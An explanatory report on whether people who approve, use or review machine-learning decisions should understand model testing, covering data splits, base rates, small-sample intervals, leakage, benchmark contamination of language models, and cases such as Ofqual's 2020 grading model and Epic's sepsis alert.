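# Should people who make consequential decisions with machine-learning systems be required to understand how those systems are tested?

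## What is being asked, and what are training, validation and test data?

In machine learning, a developer fits a mathematical model to past examples and uses it to predict the outcome of new ones, instead of writing out the rules for a decision. Doctors use such models to screen for diabetic eye disease, and police forces use them to search photo archives for a face. Some American state courts consult algorithmic risk scores in bail, parole and sentencing, though not all of those scores come from machine learning, as Baker and Hobart's *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide for US judges, explains. Few of the people who act on these predictions build models themselves. This report is about whether the law or the professions should require them to understand how developers test a model, which is a separate question from whether the models are any good.

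A supplier offers the director of a public benefits office a model that flags claims likely to be fraudulent, and the brochure gives its accuracy as 90%. A flag will hold up a payment while an investigator looks into the claim, and some claimants cannot wait long for their money. The 90% comes from a test in which somebody ran the model on a set of claims and counted how often it was right. Depending on whether the developer had already used those claims to build the model, and whether they resemble the claims her office receives, the figure may be a fair forecast of the accuracy she will get or close to worthless. The question is whether she should be required to know enough to ask about the test.

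### Who would need to know, and how much

The director is an approver, the person who decides that a model will be used. A claims officer who then sees a flag on a file and must act on it is a front-line user. If a claimant appeals, the tribunal judge is a reviewer, the person who judges a challenged decision. Under European law, the supplier is the provider, and the benefits office is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

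The director can see the test results before the model processes any claims, and she can reject the model or insist on another test. The officer may never see a test report and mostly needs to know when to doubt a flag. The judge considers the evidence months later, with a lawyer on each side and perhaps an expert witness.

The English health service divides responsibilities in a similar way. *Defining the archetypes*, by Health Education England, then the service's training body, sorts staff by what they do with AI rather than by profession or seniority. Its example is a fictional chest X-ray triage product in a hospital system. "Drivers" choose the product and agree the contract, relying on "Embedders" to critically appraise the test results and advise them. "Users", the radiographers and radiologists, act on the product's output and override it where it is prone to error. This division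 works only where the specialists exist. A small benefits office may have none, and Health Education England's *Advanced AI education for specific workforce archetypes* says the health service itself would need a "workforce transformation" to have enough of them.

An approver is also in a weaker position than it seems. Lehr and Ohm (2017), in *Playing with the Data*, divide machine learning into the work of preparing data and building the model, which they call "playing with the data", and the "running model" that results. They complain that legal scholars had studied almost nothing but the running model, although most of the choices that determine its errors come earlier. They suspect that the scholars inherited this view from police officials, since all but the biggest departments were buying finished models from private vendors, under contracts and trade-secret rules that kept the workings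 secret. A director who watches a sales demonstration also sees the running model, and the accuracy figure is one of the few pieces of evidence she has about the earlier work.

The least that could be required of people who make decisions with these systems is general awareness, meaning that they know AI systems make mistakes and can treat groups of people differently, and know whom to tell when something looks wrong. The most is the ability to build models. The ability to ask for, read and question the evidence on how a model was built and tested falls between the two, and the following sections call it machine-learning literacy. "AI literacy", the term used in laws and training courses, is broader and usually shallower.

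The dispute is mostly about that middle ability. General awareness takes little effort to acquire and has few opponents, and European law already obliges organisations to do something about it. As for building models, Baker and Hobart say judges do not need to be coders and need instead "to know good questions to ask". They write that judges need not know how to label or code training, validation or test data, but their guide explains what each data set is for and how a test goes wrong when they overlap. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, distributes the manual containing the guide to the federal judiciary. Baker and Hobart, lawyers writing for other lawyers, therefore treat the three data sets as part of the background a non-specialist should have.

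Other frameworks leave out testing. Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief on the EU rules, proposes three cumulative tiers: awareness for everyone, system-specific knowledge for people who must use AI in their jobs, and deep competence for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems. People in the top tier, which also includes those who buy high-risk tools, should be able to monitor a system, recognise malfunction and drift, detect bias and know when to override. But none of the three descriptions mentions the test results a buyer would see before the system was in use.

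### Fitting and memorising

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. For the fraud model, the inputs might be the size of a claim, the claimant's address history and the time since the last claim, and the output might be a score for how likely fraud is. The developer collects past claims whose outcome is known, and a fitting procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the scores agree with those outcomes as closely as the formula allows. A modern model may have millions of parameters or many more, which lets it fit complex patterns.

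That flexibility is also a problem. A program that simply stored 900 past claims with their outcomes would be right about every one of them but could not predict the outcome of a 901st. Conversely, the University of Cambridge's course handout *Dataset splitting* notes that a developer who knew that every possible case would appear in the training data could look up the answers instead of using machine learning.

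Real models seldom memorise so completely, but they do it in part. Suppose that, among the 900 claims, most of those filed on a Tuesday from one district happened to be fraudulent. A flexible model can treat this coincidence as a rule, improving its score on the old claims but doing worse on new ones. This is overfitting, in which a model fits accidents in its examples along with the patterns that will recur. Some types of model are more prone to it than others, as Lehr and Ohm note. One common defence is to fit many versions on overlapping samples of the data and average their predictions, so that the accidents tend to cancel out. The opposite fault is underfitting, in which a model is too crude to catch the real pattern.

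Overfitting raises a model's score on the examples used to fit it, so the developer has to hold some examples back to detect the problem.

### What each data set is for

Training data are the examples used to fit a model's parameters. The Cambridge handout shows with a small example why a single held-back set is not enough for both validation and testing.

A developer has 1,000 labelled cases, say half fraudulent and half honest. She uses 900 to fit her model and holds back 100 to test it. An existing method gets 68% of the 100 right, and hers gets 64%. She changes a setting, fits again, and gets 62%. After eight experiments she reaches 77%, stops, and reports that score.

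Now suppose the two methods are equally good. Each handles 40% of all cases reliably and does no better than a coin toss on the other 60%, so in the long run each is right 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. On any particular 100 cases, the score will vary around 70% by luck, and each change of settings in effect tosses the coins again. Say the method always gets 40 of the 100 test cases right. To score 77% or more, it must also get at least 37 of the other 60 right by luck, and the chance of that in one attempt is about 4.6%. In eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one such score is 1 − (1 − 0.046)⁸, or about 31%. Nearly one in three developers who try eight settings could therefore honestly report 77% or more for a model that is right 70% of the time.

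To avoid this, the developer divides the cases three ways, for instance 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for the test. She tries all eight versions on the validation data, which are for comparing candidates and choosing settings. She then runs the version that scored 77% once on the test data. Those cases played no part in the choice, so luck on the validation cases does not affect the result, and her expected test score is 70%. If she dislikes the result, changes a setting and runs the test again, she has turned her test data into validation data and no longer has a test. The Cambridge advice is that developers should ideally use the test data only once.

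A single clean test on 100 cases still gives only a rough estimate. On the same assumptions, about 19 results in 20 would fall between 63% and 77%; with 1,000 test cases the range shrinks to about 68% to 72%. But cases kept for testing can't be used for training, so developers have to trade one against the other. Lehr and Ohm report that analysts commonly keep 20% to 30% of the data for evaluation, and add that the right share depends on the world the model will enter. The analyst can use more data for training if that world is stable, but should keep back more for testing if it changes quickly, in the hope that the test data will capture some of the change. The size of the split is therefore a judgement, and a buyer can ask for the reasons behind it.

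### The definitions in European law

Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines training, validation and testing data in points 29 to 32. Developers use training data to fit the system's learnable parameters. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and to tune settings that fitting does not determine, such as how complex the model may become, to prevent problems such as underfitting and overfitting. The validation data set can be separate or part of the training data, with a fixed or variable split. A variable split includes rotating which part of the data the developer holds back. Testing data are for "an independent evaluation" to confirm the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

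Testing and validation are both forms of evaluation, and the word "independent" separates them here. A test in the Act's sense comes before the deployer has used the system. It confirms performance, which the Act defines as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, meaning the purpose the provider specified. If a benefits office uses a fraud score to rank housing applications, such a test does not support that use, however carefully the provider ran it. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act left these four definitions unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. They did rewrite the duty concerning AI literacy, and the section on existing laws covers whether that duty extends to understanding test data.

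Outside the Act, people use these terms inconsistently, as *How (and why) to create a good validation set* (2017), a tutorial for programmers, warns. Deep-learning engineers say "test time" when they mean running a finished model on live data. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, provides a training set and a test set and leaves contestants to set aside their own validation data. In medicine, "validation" usually means checking a finished model, and "external validation" means checking it on patients from somewhere else, which is closer to what the Act calls testing. So when a supplier tells the director that its model was "validated on 10,000 claims", she learns very little unless she also finds out whether anyone used those claims to choose between versions.

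### Other terms

Accuracy counts two kinds of mistake equally. A false positive is an honest claim that the model flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through. The two are rarely equally serious. Lehr and Ohm cite a project to forecast domestic violence among people under arrest, whose stakeholders treated a false negative as ten times as serious as a false positive. Many machine-learning methods let a developer build such a ratio into the model, so somebody has to choose one, and an accuracy figure does not show which one they chose.

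The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition is present, here the share of claims that are fraudulent. It is one half in the Cambridge example. In a benefits office it is presumably far lower, so a flag from a system with the same error rates would be less likely to be correct.

Leakage happens when information that would not be available in real use reaches a model or its test, making the test score too high. In the simplest case, the same claim appears in both the training and the test data. A subtler case would be a data field that investigators fill in only after they begin to suspect fraud. Baker and Hobart write that the history of a data set is not always known the way lawyers know the chain of custody of physical evidence, so a reviewer may find leakage hard to rule out.

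Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train and test a model and the cases it is used on. It can exist from the first day, if the supplier's claims data came from another country, or develop gradually as rules and claimants change. No way of splitting the old data fully protects against it. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, a report from Australia's defence science agency, cites Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza outbreaks accurately for several years before it suddenly went wrong.

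Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows that the advice is wrong. It is a fault in the person using the system, unlike leakage or overfitting. A tired claims officer could know exactly what test data are and still accept a mistaken flag.

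## What would a decision-maker need to be able to do with a test result?

Even if the director of the benefits office knows what training, validation and test data are, she still has to decide how much to rely on the 90% in the brochure. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong when someone uses a test score. Each has worked answers, so a professional body could test people on them, which would be hard to do with a general duty to understand AI. The arithmetic needs little beyond percentages, but some of the questions require facts from the supplier's files.

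### Did anyone use the test data to choose the model?

Suppose fifty programs each decide whether a claim is fraudulent by tossing a coin, and each is tested on the same 100 claims. A typical program will get about 50 right, give or take 5 or so. Someone who tests all fifty and keeps the best will, on average, end up with one that scored about 61%. On 100 new claims, that program will score about 50%.

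Luck raised the score in the same way in the earlier example of eight experiments, but here none of the candidates has any skill. A bigger test reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. On 1,000 claims, the best of the fifty would still score about 54%. Real candidates have some skill, and luck inflates the top score less when one candidate is much better than the rest.

An approver can make this mistake herself. If she asks ten suppliers to run their models on the same 100 claims and buys the top scorer, the winning score is probably too high, and she needs to test that model on a second batch of claims to find out how well it performs.

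Selection also affects public rankings of language models, the models behind chatbots. Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks them by users' votes between pairs of answers, let developers test several variants privately and publish only the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 variants from a family with an average rating of 1,200 raised the best score by about 50 points. Some of that gain is real, because the variants differ in skill. But a developer that submitted only one model from a better family could still rank below the best of those 20.

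The director should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tried and whether the 90% comes from claims that nobody had used to compare those versions.

### How common is the condition?

Now suppose the test was clean. The model flags 90% of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and 10% of honest claims (its false positive rate). The office has 10,000 claimants, and 1% of them are committing fraud.

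The model flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims and 990 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 8.3%, so an officer who treats a flag as near-proof of fraud will be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

The brochure is still correct. The model is right about 90 fraudulent claims and 8,910 honest ones, which is 90% of the total. If the supplier tested it on 500 fraudulent and 500 honest claims, 450 of the 500 flags were right, so the flags looked 90% reliable too. For the same model and 10,000 claims, only the base rate changes in this table:

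| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% | 90% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 69% | 90% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |

If 1% of the 10,000 claimants should be flagged, a program that flagged nobody would be right about 9,900 of them, and its supplier could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

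Whether 8.3% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged claim. The model is useful for deciding which files to read first, because it puts 90 of the 100 fraudulent claims into about a ninth of the files. Stopping a payment is a more serious step. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) gives the equivalent rule for a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. Treatment is the better choice when the probability of illness exceeds h / (h + b), where h is the harm of treating a healthy patient and b is the benefit of treating a sick one.

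For the office, h is the harm of holding up an honest payment and b is the gain from holding up a fraudulent one. If the director thinks the gain is ten times the harm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, and the share of flags that are correct falls just short of it. If she thinks the two are equal, at least half the flags must be correct. At a base rate of 1%, the supplier could reach that only by cutting the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.9%.

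### How many cases does the figure rest on?

The supplier adds that the model works equally well for disabled claimants, since it was right about 18 of the 20 in the test, which is also 90%. But with so few cases, the 95% interval (roughly, the range of true rates that could easily have produced this result) runs from about 70% to 97%. For 180 right out of 200 it would run from 85% to 93%, and for 1,800 out of 2,000 from 89% to 91%. Even a model that gets about 14% of such cases wrong would get all 20 right one time in twenty.

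A large test can contain few of the cases that matter. If the supplier tested on 10,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, the sensitivity of 90% was measured on only 100 claims, and its 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 94%. If those 100 claims are spread evenly across ten districts, each district has about ten. A district where the model caught nine of its ten has an interval of roughly 60% to 98%, so the differences in a table of results by district would mostly be due to chance.

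The same problem affects comparisons between products. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, tested 39 language models on German administrative tasks and calculated an interval for each score. In question answering, the top model was statistically indistinguishable from 15 others, and only 2 of the 38 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking clearly differed. They advise reading such rankings as broad tiers. A buyer can then choose within the top tier on cost or transparency.

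NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and an interval can cover either. The interval for the wider population is larger because it also allows for chance in which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test itself without differing significantly on new questions. The director wants to know how a model will perform on new claims, so she needs the wider interval. Neither interval accounts for flaws in how the test was set up.

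### Did information leak into the test?

Suppose the supplier tested on 1,000 claims, 400 of which came from households that also had a claim in the training data. For example, the training data might include a brother's claim and the test data his sister's from the same address, or the two sets might contain one person's claims from different years. A flexible model can in effect memorise a household by its address and bank details. Say it gets 95% of those 400 claims right, and 70% of the other 600. That is 380 + 420 = 800 correct, so the supplier reports 80% accuracy, but accuracy on households that were not in the training data is 70%.

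The supplier can avoid this by putting all of a household's claims on the same side of the split. In *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, Thomas Keevers gives a parallel example about predicting students' marks. Holding back individual students tests the model on new students at schools already in its training data, so testing it for use at new schools requires holding back whole schools. Neither split is always right. If two-fifths of next year's claims will also come from households in the training data, 80% may be a fair forecast.

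Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage errors into eight types under three headings. The first covers failures to separate training data from test data. A researcher may have no test set, leave duplicates across the training and test data, or use the whole data set to fill in missing values or choose the inputs. The second covers inputs the model should not have. One study they cite predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The third covers test sets that do not match the population the claim is about, including test sets that share patients with the training data. Earlier work had not counted some of these mismatches as leakage.

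The two Princeton computer scientists gathered reviews in which researchers had checked the machine-learning papers in their own fields. Their 2023 article covered 22 such reviews from 17 fields, with 294 papers affected by leakage. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers by its last update in May 2024. One review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 law papers, another in 39 of 50 radiology papers, and a third in only 3 of 15 medical papers.

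These counts can't show how common these errors are across science, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan call their total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suspect that medical fields make up most of the list because they look harder for mistakes. The survey also covers research papers rather than commercial systems. A commercial supplier has some reason to be more careful, because a bad model will eventually disappoint its customers, but a buyer usually sees less of the supplier's work than a journal's readers see of a paper.

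Leakage can change a conclusion completely. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better at predicting civil wars than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined this research and found leakage in every paper that made the claim. Once they corrected it, the complex models did not do substantially better.

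None of those errors was visible in the published papers. Kapoor and Narayanan had to work through the code and data to find them, which a benefits director can't do and a supplier may not allow. They propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, giving precise reasons why each type of leakage is absent. They admit that people could still make false claims on the sheet, and that checking it requires the code and data. But if a supplier filled one in, the director would have a written statement to hold the supplier to.

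She can do one part of the check herself. Whether an input is legitimate depends on when the office learns it, and her staff know that better than the supplier's engineers do. Given a list of the inputs, a claims officer could spot within minutes a field that investigators fill in after opening a case.

### Do the test cases match the real ones, and is the label what matters?

A test can be free of leakage in the narrow sense and still not represent the people a decision affects. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work showing that models for detecting pneumonia, trained on images from one hospital, did not carry over to another because the two produced images in subtly different ways. They also describe a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

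As an example of the second problem, suppose that investigators took months to settle 200 of 1,000 past claims, and the supplier dropped those claims from the test as untypical. The model gets 92% of the remaining 800 right, which is the figure in the brochure. It would have got 60% right on the 200 difficult claims, which are the ones officers would most like help with. Its accuracy on all 1,000 claims is therefore (736 + 120) / 1,000, or about 86%.

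If the supplier mixes five years of claims and holds back a random fifth for testing, the model trains on some claims that are later than the ones in its test, though in use it will never have data from the future. Training on the first four years and testing on the fifth is more realistic. Keevers recommends a rolling version, in which the analyst repeatedly predicts the next period from the ones before it. Even then, a change in the benefit rules next spring could make all five years a poor guide to new claims.

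Another concern is the label, the recorded outcome that the model predicts. The supplier's data set marks a claim as fraudulent if investigators confirmed fraud, and as honest otherwise. Suppose two districts each have 5,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, and investigators check every claim in the first district but only one in ten in the second. The records will show 100 frauds in the first and about 10 in the second, so a model that treats the first district as ten times as risky will fit them well. A clean test on held-back records will also make the model look accurate, because the labels in those records come from the same investigations. The director would then send even more investigators to the first district.

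More test data from the same source can't show whether the labels are correct. Keevers makes a similar point about diseases whose definitions change over time, arguing that where people dispute the true answer, accuracy on a test set is better understood as a measure of how well the model matches the labels. The director has to ask who decided each label, for which claims, and whether "confirmed by an investigator" is close enough to what she means by fraud. She also needs those answers for the base-rate question, because an office that investigates only some claims doesn't know its fraud rate.

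### What changes with a general-purpose model?

The director may instead buy a language model to summarise appeal letters or answer claimants' questions. Its developer did not build it for her office and has no test results for her task, only scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions used to compare models. But developers train language models on enormous quantities of text from the web, where many benchmarks are published with their answers, so the training data may include the test questions, a problem known as contamination.

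In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that it had helped to assemble. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's solution or exact details of the problem statement for some of the problems. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Contamination had therefore raised scores, while faulty tests had lowered them. OpenAI recommended a replacement benchmark, but it has since investigated that one too, after leading models' pass rate on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

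Qin, Xie and colleagues provided more direct evidence in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026). They used four openly available base models, which have not yet been trained further to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model then wrote out the complete question, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which had been in the input.

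ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz. In one case it copied a typo from the original. When the researchers gave it no credit for leaked questions, its average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. A comparable model from DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. The correction is severe, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. It may also miss some contamination, since a model can have trained on a question without reciting it.

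A buyer can't expect to detect all contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. One check that doesn't need access to the training data is to change the questions slightly. Qin and colleagues ran the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro on 89 programming tasks and then on versions with altered requirements or starting code, and its pass rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some developers' scores hold up much better than others', so contamination is a reason to look beyond the headline score without assuming that the model is weak.

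Testers can also keep the questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards institute began a programme in July 2026 that scores models on data their developers have never seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text. Keeping the questions secret deals with contamination, but the director would still have to know whether they resemble appeal letters.

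She therefore needs a local test. Dalerci and colleagues measured how much difference one makes by comparing rankings based only on public German-language data sets with rankings that also used data sets they had built around German public administration. In question answering, 16 of the 39 models (41%) moved by five or more places, and in summarisation 12 did. The two rankings still agreed broadly, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the movement was noise, since one of their own data sets had only 40 items. Public scores may therefore be good enough for drawing up a shortlist but less useful for choosing a model from it.

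A shortlist is harder to draw up for agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks with a language model, after experts had validated its classifications. They looked for realistic tasks that made up a whole process, relevance to public-sector work, and measures of cost and fairness. No benchmark met all the criteria. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports tests of ten models as agents in public-service scenarios, where the most common risks were omitted work and documents that contradicted the records. In its example of a procurement decision, the best choice was one of the least productive models, because none of its files contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate.

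Deployers who build a local test have to answer the earlier questions themselves. Suppose the director collects 200 old appeal letters and has experienced officers write down what a good summary of each must contain. Her staff then adjust the instructions they give the model until the summaries improve. Every letter they use this way becomes validation data, so they should set some aside at the start and not look at them until the end. A final test of 200 letters with 180 good summaries would still give an interval of 85% to 93%.

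Testers also need a way to mark the answers, and they often use another language model, as Dalerci and colleagues did. When they had three models mark the same 200 answers, agreement met the conventional standard of reliability on only one of the five measures. They point out that human markers often disagree about as much on such tasks. A local score should therefore come with a note of who or what marked it and how closely a second marker agreed.

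### Is a clean test enough?

The economists Dominitz and Manski would not be satisfied by good answers to all six questions. They argue that the ordinary practice of fitting a model on some data and scoring it on the rest "cannot yield generalizable lessons". It assesses a model on the one sample the developer happened to have, though another might have led to a different model. It usually tests on the population that supplied the data, while the decision-maker cares about a future population that may differ. And it measures accuracy, which leaves out how the decisions affect people.

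Dominitz and Manski would instead use statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed from the late 1930s. The analyst first lists every state of the world she considers possible, including ones in which the future differs from the past. For each state, she calculates how well each decision rule would do on average over all the samples that could have arisen. She then picks a rule by some criterion. They favour the rule with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss from not having made the best choice for the true state.

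A simplified version, without the sampling, shows how this can change a decision. The director values stopping a fraudulent payment at 10 and the harm of holding up an honest one at 1. If a share p of flags is right, holding a flagged payment gains 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1, on average. At the estimated 8.3% that is slightly negative, so she should pay. But suppose she believes only that p lies between 5% and 30%. Holding could lose her up to 0.45 per flag compared with paying, and paying could lose her up to 2.3 compared with holding, so holding has the smaller maximum regret. If she believes that p lies between 1% and 12%, the figures are 0.89 and 0.32, and she should pay. The test result can't determine which range she should believe, so she has to judge that from her knowledge of the claims.

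The proposal's weakness is that analysts can rarely carry it out. Dominitz and Manski discuss a model that predicts heart attacks from almost 250,000 emergency visits and more than 16,000 facts about patients, and concede that nobody can currently do the calculation for a problem of that size. A reviewer of their paper objected that machine learning had produced breakthroughs unimaginable fifteen years earlier. Dominitz and Manski agreed about the progress, at least for predictions in stable populations, but credited it to more data, faster computers and new methods. They didn't explain how anyone would know which models had improved, and developers have relied heavily on held-out tests to find that out.

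Dominitz and Manski think the intuitive appeal of held-out tests has helped to sell algorithms to clinicians, judges, police and managers, who may know little statistical theory but "feel that they can appraise prediction accuracy heuristically". A director who had learned only to ask whether the supplier tested on unseen data would hear "yes" and stop worrying. This is a good argument against a requirement that covers only the three data sets. It is weaker against one that also covers the base rate, the label and the population, because these are what Dominitz and Manski say an accuracy score leaves out.

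### What a non-specialist can answer alone

Two of the six questions need only arithmetic, provided the supplier gives counts as well as percentages. The director can estimate how many flags will be right from the sensitivity, the false positive rate and a plausible range for her own base rate. She or any colleague can find the interval by entering the number of cases in each group into an online calculator.

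She can also answer much of the question about resemblance and labels, perhaps better than the developer can, because she knows which claims her office investigates and what has changed since the supplier collected its data. She can't estimate how much a mismatch will lower the score without a new test on her own claims.

A decision-maker can ask whether anyone used the test data to choose the model and whether information leaked, but she can't verify the answers, as the civil war papers show. She can still recognise an evasive reply, write the answers into the contract, or pay someone to check them. A judge reviewing a decision may be in a stronger position, because a judge can order disclosure and both sides have a reason to examine what is disclosed.

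A local test of a general-purpose model takes a team. The director's officers can supply the cases and say what a good answer is, while someone else designs the sampling and runs the model. NIST wrote its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations of language models mainly for technical staff, including those at deployers. Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests. NIST also asked business decision-makers and procurement specialists to comment on that draft.

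## When have institutions relied on test results that did not show what they thought?

The benefits director is invented, but real officials have relied on test results that fail one or more of the six questions. The cases differ in whether anyone with the power to stop the model would have asked those questions. Some of the tools below use conventional statistics, not machine learning, but testing them raises the same problems.

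### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to find another way of awarding grades. It asked schools to submit the grade each student would probably have achieved in each subject, and to rank the students. The submitted grades were generous, and using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university entry, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year.

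Ofqual therefore built a model to adjust the teachers' grades. For each school and subject, it used the school's recent results, adjusted for how well the new students had done in earlier exams, to predict how many students would get each grade. It then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. In very small classes, it gave more weight to the teachers' grades.

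Ofqual chose between eleven versions of the model by having each one "predict" the 2019 grades, which it already knew. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* explains that Ofqual avoided basing the predictions on the 2019 results because doing so risked overstating the accuracy. But Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked the students by their actual marks in the 2019 exams, and described occasional tied marks as the only limitation of doing so.

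This was leakage, because Ofqual's test gave the model part of the answer, the order of the students' exam results. If the model correctly predicts that a class of 20 will get four As, six Bs, six Cs and four Ds, and assigns those grades in the order of the exam results, all 20 will be right and the test will show 100% accuracy. In 2020 the order came from teachers instead. If a teacher ranks the fifth-best student above the fourth, and makes the same mistake at the other two grade boundaries, six students get the wrong grade and the accuracy is 70%. Ofqual's test could not detect such errors.

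Even with that help, the chosen version matched the exact grade for only 68% of students in history, 65% in biology, 61% in mathematics and 27% in Italian. Mistakes in the teachers' rankings would mostly have added to these errors. Ofqual's executive summary gave more prominence to accuracy within one grade, which was above 90% in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, counting only schools with at least ten candidates in the subject. Ofqual left out schools with fewer candidates because it planned to treat small classes differently. In its table covering all schools, accuracy within one grade was above 90% in 41 subjects.

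Ofqual also pointed out that ordinary exam marking is unreliable. It argued that the model's accuracy was about the same as the chance that an examiner's marks lead to the grade a senior examiner would have given. The point about marking is fair, but the argument compares real examiners with a model that has perfect rankings. Ofqual stated that assumption in the body of the report, but not in the executive summary sentence that makes the comparison.

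Outside experts spotted the leak after Ofqual published its report on A-level results day. In the Science Media Centre's *Expert comments on the Ofqual interim report*, George Constantinides of Imperial College London said that the substituted rankings led to overestimates of accuracy. Tom Haines of the University of Bath said that the algorithm "could cheat", and that Ofqual had picked the version that cheated best. Haines's claim about the choice of version is doubtful, because all eleven versions used the same true rankings, so the leak probably raised all their scores without much affecting which scored best.

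The model had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by one or more grades, according to Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review*. All four UK nations had used similar models, and after widespread public anger their authorities reissued grades based on the schools' original submissions. The leak made the model look better than it was at lowering the right students' grades, but it didn't cause the downgrading, since any model meant to keep results in line with earlier years would have lowered generous estimates. In *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020), the regulator Ofqual concluded that appeals had been essential for students whom the model might misjudge, but the authorities reissued grades before anyone could appeal.

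Someone who asked whether information had leaked into the test could have found the fault without reading any code, because the report describes the substitution in a plain sentence. But Ofqual had both developed and approved the model, and the public saw the accuracy figures only on results day. Duong, in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, asks whether the Department for Education had seen them earlier, and finds it strange that the education secretary pleaded ignorance. A week before results day, Ofqual (2020) had assured Parliament that national results would be similar to the previous year's. The model adjusted the national totals to make this true, so the assurance was no evidence that individual students would get the right grades.

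Some people outside Ofqual had the relevant knowledge. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) had been raising concerns since the first consultations, though its statement came before the details of the test were public. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, said that regulating the operational use of models was not its role. Its review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), found that professional consensus on the method had been limited and concluded that those who commission models, typically ministers, should understand the assumptions. An education secretary who understood leakage would still have needed to see the test design before August.

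### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Hospitals that buy a model are better placed to check it than ministers who must decide quickly, because they can test it on their own patients. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic medical records, built a model into its software that scores patients and alerts staff when one may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the model.

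Researchers often judge sepsis prediction models by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, with a total cohort of 922,754, and estimated an AUC of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70.

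In 2021, Wong and colleagues ran an outside test of a sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, it would have missed 67 and raised about 240 false alarms.

Epic's figures weren't necessarily wrong, since some hospitals may well have got the performance it advertised. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUCs outside researchers found at different hospitals ranged from 0.47, which is worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The meta-analysis had a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, which means that almost all the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. A manager could therefore learn little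 about how the model would perform at a fourth hospital from an interval based on three, and the best way to find out was to run it there.

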